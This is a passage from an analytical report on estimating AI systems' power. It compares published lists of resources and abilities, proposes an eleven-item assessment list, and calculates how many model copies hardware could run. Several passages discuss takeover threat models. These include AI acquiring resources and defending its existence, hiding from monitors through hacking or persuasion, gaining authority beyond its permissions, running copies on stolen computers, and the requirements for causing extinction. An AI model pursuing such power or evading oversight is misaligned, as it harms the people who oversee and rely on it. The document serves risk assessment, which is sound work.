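In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) deliberately leave out resources. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose cognitive abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They divide these abilities into ten domains taken from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from more than a century of research on tests of human cognitive ability. The domains are reasoning about unfamiliar problems, mathematics, general knowledge, literacy, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory processing and speed. Each counts for 10 per cent of an overall score. GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent. Both scored zero for storing new long-term memories.

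Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains exclude six physical or sensory abilities from a standard set of 16 broad human abilities, as *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) notes. They also exclude specialised know-how with economic value. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) observes that autonomous agency is missing too. The definition does not settle whether performing well when prompted is enough, so a system could get full marks without ever acting unprompted.

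Hendrycks and colleagues define several strategically important kinds of AI separately from the score, which they do not present as a measure of power. These kinds, which could arrive before or after AGI, include "Cyberwarfare AI", which can plan and carry out complex campaigns against critical infrastructure, and "Self-Sustaining AI", which can operate indefinitely, acquire resources and defend its existence. A system might meet either definition with a middling score, and a system with a perfect score might be running on a disconnected computer.

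Others object to the score even as a measure of intelligence. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system scoring 90 per cent for speed and zero for long-term memory storage would get nine points from those two domains, and doubts that a system unable to retain anything new is generally intelligent. According to *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025), adding up the domain scores assumes that strength in one domain can make up for having no ability in another. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile.

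They also describe "capability contortions", in which a system uses a strength to cover a weakness. A model that recalls facts unreliably may look them up with a search tool. A model that cannot form lasting memories may instead keep a large amount of text in its context window, which takes a lot of computation and fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated experience. An estimate of power should count such workarounds wherever they work, even though a psychologist studying what a mind can do unaided has good reason to discount them. An agent that looks up the right answer can act on it just as well as one that remembers it. However, the assessor should credit the search tool and not the model, because somebody can disconnect the tool.

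### Including authority and surroundings

The most inclusive of these schemes is also the newest. In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki organised the factors that shape a system's effective power in one expression:

*P*<sub>effective</sub> = *F*(**c**, *a*, *r*, *d*, *k*; *η*)

The symbols stand for:

- **c**, the cognitive capabilities relevant to the case;
- *a*, autonomy;
- *r*, access to resources;
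- *d*, delegated authority;
- *k*, coordination and coupling with other systems;
- *η*, the environment, including institutions and controls.

Sienicki and Sienicki use the function *F* only to show that effective power depends on these factors, and they give it no formula or scale. They do not assume that every factor must be present or that more of any factor always means more risk. For example, extra resources can go into monitoring and recovery, and better coordination can help the people who oversee a system.

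Sienicki and Sienicki improve on the earlier lists mainly by listing authority separately. Like Stix and colleagues, they distinguish permission from technical access. They also distinguish both from a system's influence on a person who has the right to decide.

Their treatment of coordination also covers accidents. Systems that share a model, data or instructions may all make the same error at once, and the combined harm may be large even if no system intended it or directed the others. This tendency to fail together matters for risk, but it does not make any of the systems better able to bring about an outcome against opposition. An assessor of power should record it separately from copies' ability to work together.

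The expression is too coarse to use as a checklist. The single letter *r* covers computation, data, money, communications, tools, infrastructure and help from people. Autonomy and authority also overlap. An agent that works for a week without supervision does so partly because it can stay on the task and partly because people let it.

### The lists compared

| List | Made for | Counted as resources | Counted as abilities | Main gaps |
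|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sotala, four categories | Comparing digital minds with people | Processing power, memory, copies | Self-modification, co-operation, unbiased reasoning | Money, machines, authority |
| Bostrom, ten advantages | Showing how digital minds could exceed brains | Five hardware advantages, duplicates | Goal coordination, memory sharing, new modules | Anything outside the mind except sensors |
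| Bostrom, six superpowers | Identifying skills useful for world takeover | None, since the skills obtain them | All six | Starting resources, authority |
| Carlsmith, eleven mechanisms | Illustrating how an AI might gain power, and its limits | Compute, money, infrastructure, labour | Hacking, secrecy, technology development, coordination | Authority, and planning, which he assumes |
| Shevlane and colleagues, nine capabilities | Testing models for extreme risks | None directly, though self-proliferation involves money and computers | All nine | Ordinary skills, physical means, authority |
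| Company frameworks, early 2026 | Deciding when to add safeguards | None | Mainly weapons-related, cyber and AI research abilities | Strategy, earning, nearly all resources |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, ten domains | Defining human-level intelligence | None | All ten, including knowledge and speed | Bodies, agency, money, authority |
| Sienicki and Sienicki, six factors | Explaining why intelligence alone is not power | Resource access, delegated authority | Cognitive capabilities, part of autonomy and coordination | Detail within each factor |

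The middle columns sort the entries by the definitions used here, and some of the compilers would disagree with the sorting. Together, the lists contain most of what an assessor needs, but merging them would produce more than fifty entries, many of them different names for the same thing.

### Tests for a good list

A list should not count anything twice. Suppose a system has the hardware to run 1,000 copies, each doing the work of one skilled person. Sotala lists both parallel processing power and copyability, and Bostrom lists both the number of computing elements and duplicability. An assessor who entered 1,000 under both headings in either list and multiplied them would credit the system with the work of a million people, although the hardware can support only a thousand copies. To avoid this, she should enter each fact on only one line.

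Two items may stay on the list even if one can produce the other. Money can buy compute, but unspent money is still worth recording, and the balance falls when the system spends it. Abilities are harder to separate. Hendrycks and colleagues note that advanced mathematics requires reasoning as well as mathematical skill, and that recognising an image requires both vision and knowledge. An assessor can at least track which test supports which rating, so that she does not use one good result as evidence for two abilities.

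Each item should also be observable, meaning that the assessor can name a record or test that would change her estimate of it. A bank statement does this for money. For political strategy, Shevlane and colleagues suggest high scores in forecasting competitions about world affairs. These scores are easy to observe but are indirect evidence, since a system that can predict the result of a negotiation may not be able to win one. Secrecy is harder to observe because a system that is very good at it leaves little evidence. Testers can still set up a trial in which they know what the system did and check whether the monitors notice. Optimization power does not meet this requirement at all. It is close to the quantity the assessment is meant to estimate, so it cannot also be an input.

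Finally, the assessor should be able to imagine the system without an item and identify what difference that would make. The office agent could not have disclosed the staff records without email, so email belongs on the list. Removing musical judgement, which falls under auditory processing in the list by Hendrycks and colleagues, would not have changed that outcome or the misdirected payments. "Intelligence" is too broad, because removing it would stop everything and so would not show which part of it mattered. The RAND team's four requirements for extinction pass the test, because the attempt would fail if any one of them were missing.

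Removing one item at a time can mislead an assessor when another item could replace it. For example, a system might be able to get computing time either by renting it or by persuading a university to lend some. It could still get computing time if it lost only its money or only its persuasive skill, so neither would seem to matter, but it couldn't if it lost both. An assessor should therefore also remove likely substitutes together.

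### Speed, knowledge, reputation and trust

Sotala and Bostrom list *speed* under hardware, while Hendrycks and colleagues list it as an ability. It matters in any competition over time. Sotala calculates that a mind running 10 per cent faster than an otherwise equal rival would gain more than a month each year. A model's speed depends on its hardware and on how many steps it takes to reach an answer. GPT-5 scored only 3 out of 10 for speed. It could read, write and calculate quickly, but it was slow with images and sound and often took a long time to answer in its "thinking" mode.

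The simplest solution is to count the working pace of each running copy as part of the system's resources. Abilities then need a stated time limit. If a tester rates a system on how much of a software project it can finish in an hour, the rating already reflects its pace, so adding a bonus for speed would count pace twice. Reaction time needs separate attention only where the outcome depends on it, as it might in financial trading or in defending a computer network during an attack.

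*Knowledge* can be in a model's weights or outside them. What a model learnt in training comes with every copy and is hard to remove without changing the model. It also affects the result of nearly every test of ability. A model that knows no chemistry will do badly at chemical research, so an assessor who rates its research should not score its knowledge of chemistry separately. Files, databases and passwords count as resources because a system can gain or lose them overnight while its weights stay the same. As Sienicki and Sienicki point out, access to a database can supply information that was missing from training and so change what the whole system can do.

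Some knowledge loses value over time or as it spreads. A password is useless once its owner has changed it, and knowing about an undisclosed flaw in a program stops being an advantage once everyone has fixed it. The record should therefore include who else has the information and how long it is likely to remain useful.

*Reputation* is what other people believe about a system because of its past behaviour. It is a resource because a system can gain or lose it. Sotala's corporate adviser had a strong reputation but no formal authority. People may extend one copy's reputation to every other copy of the same model, so a serious mistake by one could damage the reputation of all of them. An assessor can look for evidence in track records, customer ratings and the share of recommendations that people accept.

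*Trust* doesn't need a separate entry because it overlaps with delegated authority, reputation and persuasion. An assessor can separate them by asking what the trust has already produced. If a finance manager trusts an agent and has raised its payment limit, the higher limit counts as delegated authority. If she has kept the limit but approves the agent's requests without reading them, the agent has more authority in practice than the rules give it, and the assessor should record both levels. If she only thinks well of the agent, that counts as reputation, which may lead to wider permissions later. The agent's skill at winning her over belongs under persuasion.

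### The working list

Applying the tests leaves seven resources and four abilities.

| Item | What to record | Evidence | Effect of removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Resources** | | | |
| Compute | The hardware the system can use, and for how long | Hardware counts, usage logs | It cannot run |
| Copies | The number of instances, their working pace, and how well they share work | Process logs, trials of joint work | One instance has to do everything |
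| Algorithms | The methods, including scaffolding, that determine how much the system gets from its compute | The compute it needs to reach a fixed score | The same work takes more compute |
| Knowledge | Information the system can use, chiefly files, databases and passwords outside the weights | Access logs, comparison of results with and without the material | It has only what it learnt in training |
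| Money | Balance, credit, income, and any reputation that helps it to earn | Bank statements, contracts, customer records | It cannot pay for services or labour |
| Physical means | Actuators, including hired people, and what they need to keep working | Inventories, control permissions, maintenance records | It can affect the world only through information |
| Delegated authority | The decisions and actions that people permit, both in the rules and in practice | Permission settings, approval records | It needs consent, or a way round a barrier, at every step |
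| **Abilities** | | | |
| Strategising | Planning over long periods and adapting to obstacles and opponents | Long tasks, simulated contests | It can follow only short or ready-made plans |
| Hacking | Finding and exploiting flaws in computer systems | Controlled security exercises | It can use only the systems already open to it |
| Persuasion | Changing what people believe and do, honestly or by deception | Experiments with volunteers | It has to rely on payment and authority |
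| Research | Producing new knowledge and technology, including better AI | Research tasks whose results experts check | It has to work with existing methods |

The list has no separate entry for economic productivity, which is one of Bostrom's categories. A system earns money by selling research, translation, bookkeeping or other work, so an assessor who rated both the work and the earning would count the same ability twice. Income therefore goes under money. Self-improvement goes under research, and any gains from it will appear as better algorithms or higher ratings for other abilities.

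Autonomy should be split between strategising, which includes an agent's ability to keep to a long task without help, and delegated authority, which includes people's willingness to leave it unsupervised. Situational awareness also belongs under strategising, since a system uses it mainly to decide when and how to act. A system's skill at hiding counts as hacking if it has to fool a program and as persuasion if it has to fool a person.

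The list leaves out the environment, which Sienicki and Sienicki's expression includes. Affordances such as internet access are already recorded in the starting position. Defenders, competitors and regulators are covered in the separate step that accounts for opposition, because their strength can change while what the system has and can do stays the same.

The eleven entries are a default, and some outcomes need a more detailed list. For an outcome as extreme as human extinction, physical means should be split into at least two entries, one for the machines the system could use against people and one for the robots, power supplies and spare parts that would keep it running once its human maintainers were gone.

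## Estimating compute, copies, algorithms and knowledge

Compute, copies, algorithms and knowledge are four of the seven resources on the working list, and they depend on one another. Hardware limits how much computation a system can do. Algorithms determine how much computation each copy needs, and therefore how many copies the hardware can run. Knowledge affects how useful each copy is.

### Turning hardware into copy-years

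A *copy-year* is one instance of a system running at a stated working pace for one year. The number of copy-years that some hardware can supply follows from a single division:

copy-years = available compute ÷ (compute per token × tokens per copy per year)

The compute per token depends mostly on the size of the model. For each token, a model does about one multiplication and one addition with every weight it uses, or 2 FLOP per weight. Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* (October 2025), the research institute Epoch AI assumes that GPT-5 uses 50 billion to 300 billion weights at a time, which gives 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP per token.

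In an invented example with round numbers, a developer has 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP available, 25 times the figure given earlier for training GPT-4. Its model uses 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, and each copy produces 10 tokens a second continuously. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so each copy produces 316 million tokens a year and uses 6.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. Dividing 5 × 10²⁶ by 6.3 × 10¹⁹ gives about 8 million copy-years.

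That is a total running time, so the developer could use it to run 8 million copies for a year or, with hardware four times as fast, 32 million copies for three months.

The next table uses different inputs. *Utilisation* is the share of the hardware's rated capacity that goes to useful arithmetic. The first row assumes 100 per cent, which no real data centre achieves.

| Change to the invented case | Copy-years |
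|---|---|
| None | 7.9 million |
| A tenth of the compute | 790,000 |
| 1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token | 16 million |
| 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token | 2.6 million |
| 100 tokens a second | 790,000, each with ten times the output |
| 30 per cent utilisation | 2.4 million |
| 5 per cent utilisation | 400,000 |
| 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token and 5 per cent utilisation | 130,000 |

The two utilisation figures are the ends of the range that Epoch AI assumes for running models. Published figures for training compute usually include only the operations that the chips actually performed, so they already allow for idle capacity during training. An assessor who starts from such a figure should multiply the estimated copy-years by the ratio of serving utilisation to training utilisation. If the chips ran at 40 per cent in training and would run at 10 per cent when serving the model, the estimate falls to a quarter.

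### Why so much capacity sits idle

Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) models, as an example, how Kimi K2.6, an openly available model with a trillion weights, runs on racks of 72 Nvidia chips. To produce the next token, the chips have to fetch about 500 gigabytes of weights from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. One fetch can serve every conversation the rack is handling at that moment, so the rack works best with many users at once, about 870 if each supplies 8,000 tokens of text and gets 1,000 back.

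Each conversation also needs its own memory, about 280 megabytes for 8,000 tokens of text and more as the text gets longer. Epoch AI fitted its model to 111 real test runs and found that the chips achieved about 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed.

The number of copies a developer can run depends heavily on the length of the text in each request. Epoch AI estimates that the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40 per cent of all AI computing power at the end of 2025, could produce 20 billion tokens a second from such a model if each request came with 8,000 tokens of text, but only 500 million if it came with 128,000. At 10 tokens a second per copy, the chips could run 2 billion copies with the shorter text and 50 million with the longer. Agents on long tasks process a lot of text, so an estimate of their number based on short chats will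 be far too high.

Sharing also helps to explain why estimates of the compute per copy disagree so much. *Keep the Future Human*, cited earlier, allows about 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a model working at human pace. At that rate, 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would supply about 5,000 copy-years, compared with 8 million at the 2 × 10¹² FLOP per second that the model in the invented case performs. But a copy can tie up far more capacity than it uses, and one with a whole rack to itself would occupy about 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second. The low figure per copy is right only for an operator who runs hundreds of copies at once on the same hardware.

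### Published estimates of an AI workforce

Holden Karnofsky made the best-known calculation of this kind in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (Cold Takes, 2022). He imagined that the first AI able to do any job a person can do remotely would arrive around 2036. Drawing on a report by Ajeya Cotra, he assumed it would take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and 10¹⁴ FLOP per second to run. The compute used for training could run the system for 10¹⁶ seconds, which is equivalent to running about 300 million copies for a year. He compared the result with the world's working-age population of about 5 billion.

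The invented case gives about a fortieth as many copies as Karnofsky's estimate, because he assumed 2,000 times as much compute in total and 50 times as much per copy. Current models need less compute to run than his hypothetical one, but they also cannot do every remote job, so they don't show whether he assumed too much compute per copy. His larger claim was that AI systems with no more than human skills could be dangerous through numbers alone. That depends on the copies working together well, which this calculation doesn't test.

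In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, describes a smaller and faster workforce. He repeats his definition of "powerful AI", which he summarises as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By that definition, the hardware that trained the model could run millions of instances, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He expected clusters of the necessary size by about 2027.

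The copy-year formula gives a rough check. If human pace is 10 tokens a second and each token takes 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP, a million copies running at 10 times human pace need about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP a year. At 100 times human pace, they need ten times as much. A cluster that could do 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in three months could do 2 × 10²⁷ in a year, enough for about 3 million copies at the lower speed or 300,000 at the higher one. Amodei also imagines a country of 50 million geniuses in a thought experiment about national security, but he doesn't derive that number from any amount of hardware.

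Epoch AI estimated the workforce that existing hardware could support. It began with the roughly 480,000 H100-equivalents it thought OpenAI used to run models in 2025. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip.) After allowing for utilisation, these could do about 10²⁵ FLOP a day, enough for 10 trillion to 100 trillion tokens. A separate estimate from the number of ChatGPT messages gave about 20 trillion, and Epoch AI settled on 19 trillion.

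It then had to decide how many tokens make a day's work, and this affected the answer more than anything else:

- People think at around 380 words a minute, or about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. On that basis OpenAI could deploy 80 million digital workers.
- GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour, or 800,000 to 8 million for a day's work. On that basis the figure is 2.4 million to 24 million.

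Epoch AI combined the two and estimated 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. It stresses that this estimate covers only tasks that AI can already do. Using the same conversions and 250 working days in a year, the invented case's 8 million copy-years would equal about 42 million years of human work if tokens matched thoughts, and between 1.3 million and 13 million years at GPT-5's rate on the software tasks.

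*How Many Digital Employees Can Global Compute Power Support?* (March 2026), a post on the personal blog 01.me, estimates 6.8 million AI workers for the whole world, based partly on how many the industry's annual revenue of about $90 billion would pay for. This is close to Epoch AI's 7 million only by coincidence, because Epoch AI's figure covers OpenAI alone. OpenAI used only 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The 01.me post also assumes that each worker produces 100 tokens a second throughout a 40-hour week, or 2.9 million tokens per working day, which is twelve times Epoch AI's figure for human thought.

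All of these are estimates of what hardware could support. Nobody publishes a count of all running agents, and the best-documented count of agents working together is still the one from the Hugging Face case, about 1,200. A running copy may also be less useful than an employee. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported on a trial of six models, including Anthropic's Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own office. None of them met its standard for employees.

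### Why a million copies are not a million experts

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose that an organisation asks *n* copies for an estimate and averages the answers, and that the errors of any two copies have a correlation of ρ. The average is then only as reliable as one from this many independent experts:

effective number = *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

A million copies are worth a million experts if ρ is zero but only ten if ρ is 0.1, and adding more copies then hardly helps. The formula applies to judgement, not to every kind of work. A million copies that each translate a different document do a million translations, however similar the copies are.

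Phil Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, sees the similarity of copies as a severe limitation in research. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have moved quantum mechanics forward faster than a hundred copies of Einstein could have. He expects the problem to ease because developers can alter neural networks more freely than anyone can alter a brain, and could train members of a team to think differently. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo raised a related worry about values in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez. He said that if a handful of companies each ran a million copies of a few leading models, "basically 10 minds" would be deciding almost everything.

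Copies also have to agree on who does what. A group of 1,200 agents contains about 719,000 pairs, so they cannot all consult one another about everything. A hierarchy needs far fewer connections, but it adds delay, and each summary passed up it loses detail. Trammell lists what a million AI researchers would need to do to be useful: make plans that don't duplicate one another, learn from each other's results, spread out across the promising directions, and combine their work. Duplication is especially wasteful in research because making the same discovery a second time adds almost nothing.

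AI systems have advantages as colleagues because new instances can start with the same background material and exchange code and records of experiments. Trammell therefore thinks that moving from human to AI researchers could sharply increase the number who can usefully work at once. He calls the methods that make this possible *parallelization technology* and gives Anthropic's software for teams of agents as an example. However, the methods available at any given time limit how large a useful team can be.

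Some work cannot be divided at all. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl gave the standard formula in 1967, and Sotala applies it to digital minds. If a fraction *f* of a job can be split among *n* workers, the whole job goes faster by a factor of:

1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*)

When 95 per cent of a job can be split, 1,000 copies finish it 19.6 times as fast as one copy, and eight million copies finish it 20 times as fast. Sotala adds, drawing on later work, that people with more processors usually take on larger problems, and that the part that can be split grows with the problem. Extra copies may therefore produce a more thorough result even when they cannot produce it sooner.

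Trammell's example is a robot factory whose owner wants to double its productivity in ten minutes. No number of today's engineers could do it, because somebody has to find an improvement, install it and test it, then repeat the process several times. The same limit applies to experiments in AI research, since later steps in a training run must wait for earlier ones.

For tasks like these, the speed of a single copy matters more than the number of copies. GPT-5 uses between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on an hour-long software task. At 10 tokens a second, one copy would take 3 to 28 hours to produce them in sequence. The 8 million copies in the invented case could together do a huge amount of work, but each would be slower than a human programmer. In a contest that lasts a few hours, a thousand fast copies may be more useful than a million slow ones.

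Trammell suggests measuring these limits by giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined research problem for a fixed period, and observing when additional agents mostly repeat each other's work. Based on the result, an assessor could credit a system with, for example, 500 useful copies even if its hardware could run 50,000.

### Algorithms and the cost of a copy

Better algorithms let the same hardware do more. Sotala cites advisers to the US President, who reported that computers became about 43 million times better at one production-planning problem between 1988 and 2003. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

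In the copy-year formula, a better algorithm may reduce the compute per token or the number of tokens a copy needs to finish a task. An assessor who has measured both for the current system has already accounted for its algorithms, and needs estimates of algorithmic progress only to project the number of copies into the future.

These estimates measure different things. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* compared 231 models to estimate how quickly the compute needed for a given level of performance was falling, counting only the main stage of training. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model that achieves a given score falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, and tried to remove the effects of competition and cheaper hardware to isolate the effect of better algorithms. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026) surveyed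 existing estimates of training efficiency and gave a best guess that includes the later stages of training.

The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI. The paper looked at the model that reached each level of ability with the least compute, including levels that other models had already reached. The table applies each estimate to the invented case's 8 million copy-years.

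| Estimate | Gain in efficiency per year | Copy-years after one year |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, main stage of training | 2.8 times (1.8 to 5.3) | 22 million |
| *The Price of Progress*, algorithms' share of running cost | About 3 times | 24 million |
| Amodei's guess in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | About 4 times | 32 million |
| Epoch AI, all training | 10 times (2 to 50) | 80 million (16 million to 400 million) |
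| MIRI, catching up with earlier models | About 60 times | 480 million |

The last column assumes that the compute needed to run a model falls at the same rate as the compute needed to train it. This is roughly true when a developer uses a better method to make a smaller model with the same skills. It is false when a new method reduces training compute but not the model's size, or when the model gets its better results by thinking for longer, which takes more tokens.

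The estimates from 3 to 4 times a year do not independently confirm one another, because *The Price of Progress* measured the cost of running models and Epoch AI measured the cost of training them. A reader who commented on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* thought 60 times a year was too high, because developers increasingly tune their models to the tests and the test questions leak into the training data. The same reader thought 3 was too low, because estimates from the main stage of training leave out later improvements and *distillation*, in which a small model learns from the answers of a larger one.

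The evidence in Epoch AI's survey is weak, with error bars on the estimates running from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. Developers rarely disclose how much compute they used, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so researchers have few models to compare. A critic pointed out that one estimate, which the survey's writer helped produce, could be up to nine times too high because it assumed that all companies had equally good methods.

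Gains in algorithmic efficiency may also depend on using more compute. In small experiments, the *transformer*, the design that nearly all current language models use, was 6.3 times as efficient as the older *LSTM* design with 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient with 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. If gains depend on scale in this way, a developer that stopped buying hardware might also see its algorithms improve more slowly. However, these experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and the study extrapolated from them to 10²³ FLOP.

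*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the "AI population" at a given level of ability could grow about 25-fold a year, by multiplying 2.5-fold annual growth in the hardware for running models by a 10-fold annual gain in the efficiency of running them. The 10-fold figure is based largely on falling prices, with some support from trends in training. Cheaper hardware accounts for part of the fall in prices and also helps developers buy more hardware, so the multiplication probably counts some progress twice. If the 10-fold figure is replaced with the 3-fold gain that *The Price of Progress* estimates for algorithms alone, the population would grow about 7.5-fold a year.

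Hardware growth is better documented. Epoch AI expects the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size to grow by a factor of about 3.4 a year. According to its October 2026 figures, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Developers don't have to use this growth to run more copies, and they have usually preferred to run better models. An assessor who assumes both more copies and a large improvement in skill has to show that there is enough compute for both.

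### Knowledge in weights, data, documents and practice

Tests of ability already cover the knowledge in a system's weights, but other kinds of knowledge need their own estimates. Training data is useful to whoever trains the next model, but it does little for a system that is already running unless the system or its developer can use it for further training. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, including on simulated environments in which models practise tasks. An assessor who expects a system to improve should therefore ask what data its developer can train on that rivals cannot.

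Documents and databases are useful immediately, but reading them takes compute. Epoch AI's Blackwell estimate fell from 2 billion copies to 50 million entirely because each copy was given 16 times as much text. A company could not run 2 billion copies that each had a long project file in its context.

*Tacit skill* is what people know from practice and cannot fully write down, such as a technician's sense that an experiment is going wrong. Text contains little of it, so a system mostly has to gain it by trying things and remembering the results. Current systems appear to be poor at this. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a test in which models repeatedly play a complex board game, and reported that the models struggle to learn from experience. Similarly, Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories.

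When one copy of an AI system learns something while working, the other copies don't gain it unless the first copy writes useful notes or someone trains the lesson into the weights. A tester could let one copy practise a task, give its notes to a new copy, and measure how much of the improvement carries over. If most of it carried over, the number of copies would matter much more than it does now, because each copy could benefit from the experience of all the others.

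### Many pieces of content or a few general algorithms

The economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had a long dispute over how much weight to give to algorithms and how much to knowledge. They debated it in 2008 on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for.

Hanson held that a mind is capable mainly because of its *content*, meaning many pieces of knowledge and small methods that each help with a few tasks. He was sympathetic to Cyc, a project whose staff had spent decades entering common-sense facts into a computer by hand. On this view, powerful AI comes from thousands of modest improvements rather than a single discovery. Different teams make these improvements and buy, sell and copy each other's work, so the leader is never far ahead of the world as a whole.

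Yudkowsky gave more importance to *architecture*, the general design by which a mind learns and reasons. His main example was human evolution. Human and chimpanzee brains share much the same plan, and a fairly small number of changes separates the two species, yet only humans have gone to the moon. He thought a small team with a few deep insights might similarly build an AI that acquired the content for itself and surpassed everyone else. He also doubted that AIs of different designs could exchange much of what they knew. Hanson answered that people owe their success largely to culture, which lets them accumulate and share discoveries.

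The dispute affects what an assessor should look for. If Hanson was right, the best evidence of future power is a large store of data and working methods, and a newcomer with a clever design but no data is not much of a threat. If Yudkowsky was right, a system with modest resources might be about to become powerful, and assessors would have little warning.

In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learnt to play the board game Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as support for his side, since a simple general method had made centuries of human knowledge of the game unnecessary. Hanson replied that success in one narrow game was weak evidence of how many separate skills a general mind needs. A Go program can also generate as much experience as needed by playing itself, but this is not possible in medicine or law.

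Language models offer broader but mixed evidence. In Yudkowsky's favour, one design now writes software, translates and answers questions about chemistry, and nobody entered the facts by hand. Epoch AI observes that GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years apart, do not look very different as algorithms. In the experiments that compared transformers with LSTMs, most of the estimated gain at large scale came from just two changes, the transformer itself and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data.

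Several other findings support Hanson's view. The general design is of little use without an enormous amount of text. Epoch AI, following the researcher Beren Millidge, thinks that better data probably accounts for most of the recent gains in efficiency, so "algorithmic progress" may be the wrong name for them. Content also transfers easily between models. DistilBERT, an early product of distillation, kept 97 per cent of a larger model's abilities and took about 3 per cent of the compute to train. Developers could therefore trade content as Hanson predicted, at least where one can obtain answers from another's model.

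Yudkowsky and Hanson had treated architecture and content as alternatives, but language models acquire their content through a fairly simple architecture. Yudkowsky seems to have been closer to right about how simple the design could be, and Hanson about how much the system would have to absorb. So far, neither simple design nor easy copying has let a small team in a basement overtake everyone else, because training a leading model takes a very large amount of hardware. An assessor should therefore be more concerned about a new design when its owner also has data and compute to use with it.

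### Compute a developer has and compute a system commands

Every estimate of copies above starts from hardware that people own. How much of that hardware counts as the system's depends on who can decide what the machines do.

A developer may use a large amount of compute but have limited control over it, because other companies own it. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates that OpenAI used the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s in 2025, up from 103,000 in 2023. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent most of their compute, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The owner may also be a competitor, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent an entire data centre of about 300,000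 H100-equivalents from xAI.

A developer can't necessarily use all the compute its parent company owns, either. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but Epoch AI guesses that slightly less than half of it served Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, with much of the rest rented to customers or used for other products. Developers also don't control all the compute that runs their models. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out, when a cloud company offers a model to its own customers, the developer may earn money from those machines but be unable to switch them to research.

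An AI system controls even less compute. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its compute to run models for users and the rest for research, including training. The half for users was equivalent to about 850,000 H100s, but most of the model copies running on it were answering unrelated customers, and none could redirect the others. An agent controls only the machines on which it can start a program, within whatever limits somebody enforces.

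An AI system might get more compute by paying for it. At $10 per million tokens, the price that Epoch AI uses for GPT-5's output, running one copy for a year at 10 tokens a second costs about $3,200, not counting any charge for the text the copy reads. The system might also take compute without permission. In 2012, Sotala estimated that a digital mind could run 12,000 copies of itself on stolen computing power. He assumed that it could take over about 350,000 computers, as many as were in the largest known criminal networks, that each computer was 100 times as powerful as a personal computer of the time, and that each copy needed 10¹³ FLOP per second.

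Sotala's division leaves out memory. A model like Kimi K2.6 has 500 gigabytes of weights, far more than an ordinary personal computer can hold in working memory, and splitting a copy among machines in different houses would make it extremely slow. Hijacked home computers are therefore poorly suited to running copies of a large model, and it matters more whether the system could get into a data centre.

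A sensible record therefore gives separate figures for what the developer can use, what the system can use now, and what the system could plausibly obtain. For the invoice agent in Leeds, the developer's figure might be a million chips. If the agent cannot start another instance, its own figure is one copy, running at a speed someone else sets.

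## Estimating money, physical means and delegated authority

An AI system's computations affect the world outside the computer only when a bank moves money, a machine or a person moves an object, or an organisation treats a decision as made. These effects require money, physical means and delegated authority, which are harder to count than chips because they depend partly on other people, who can freeze an account, unplug a machine or withdraw a permission.

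### Three sums of money

An assessor needs separate figures for what the developer earns, what the agent may spend, and what the agent could earn and keep.

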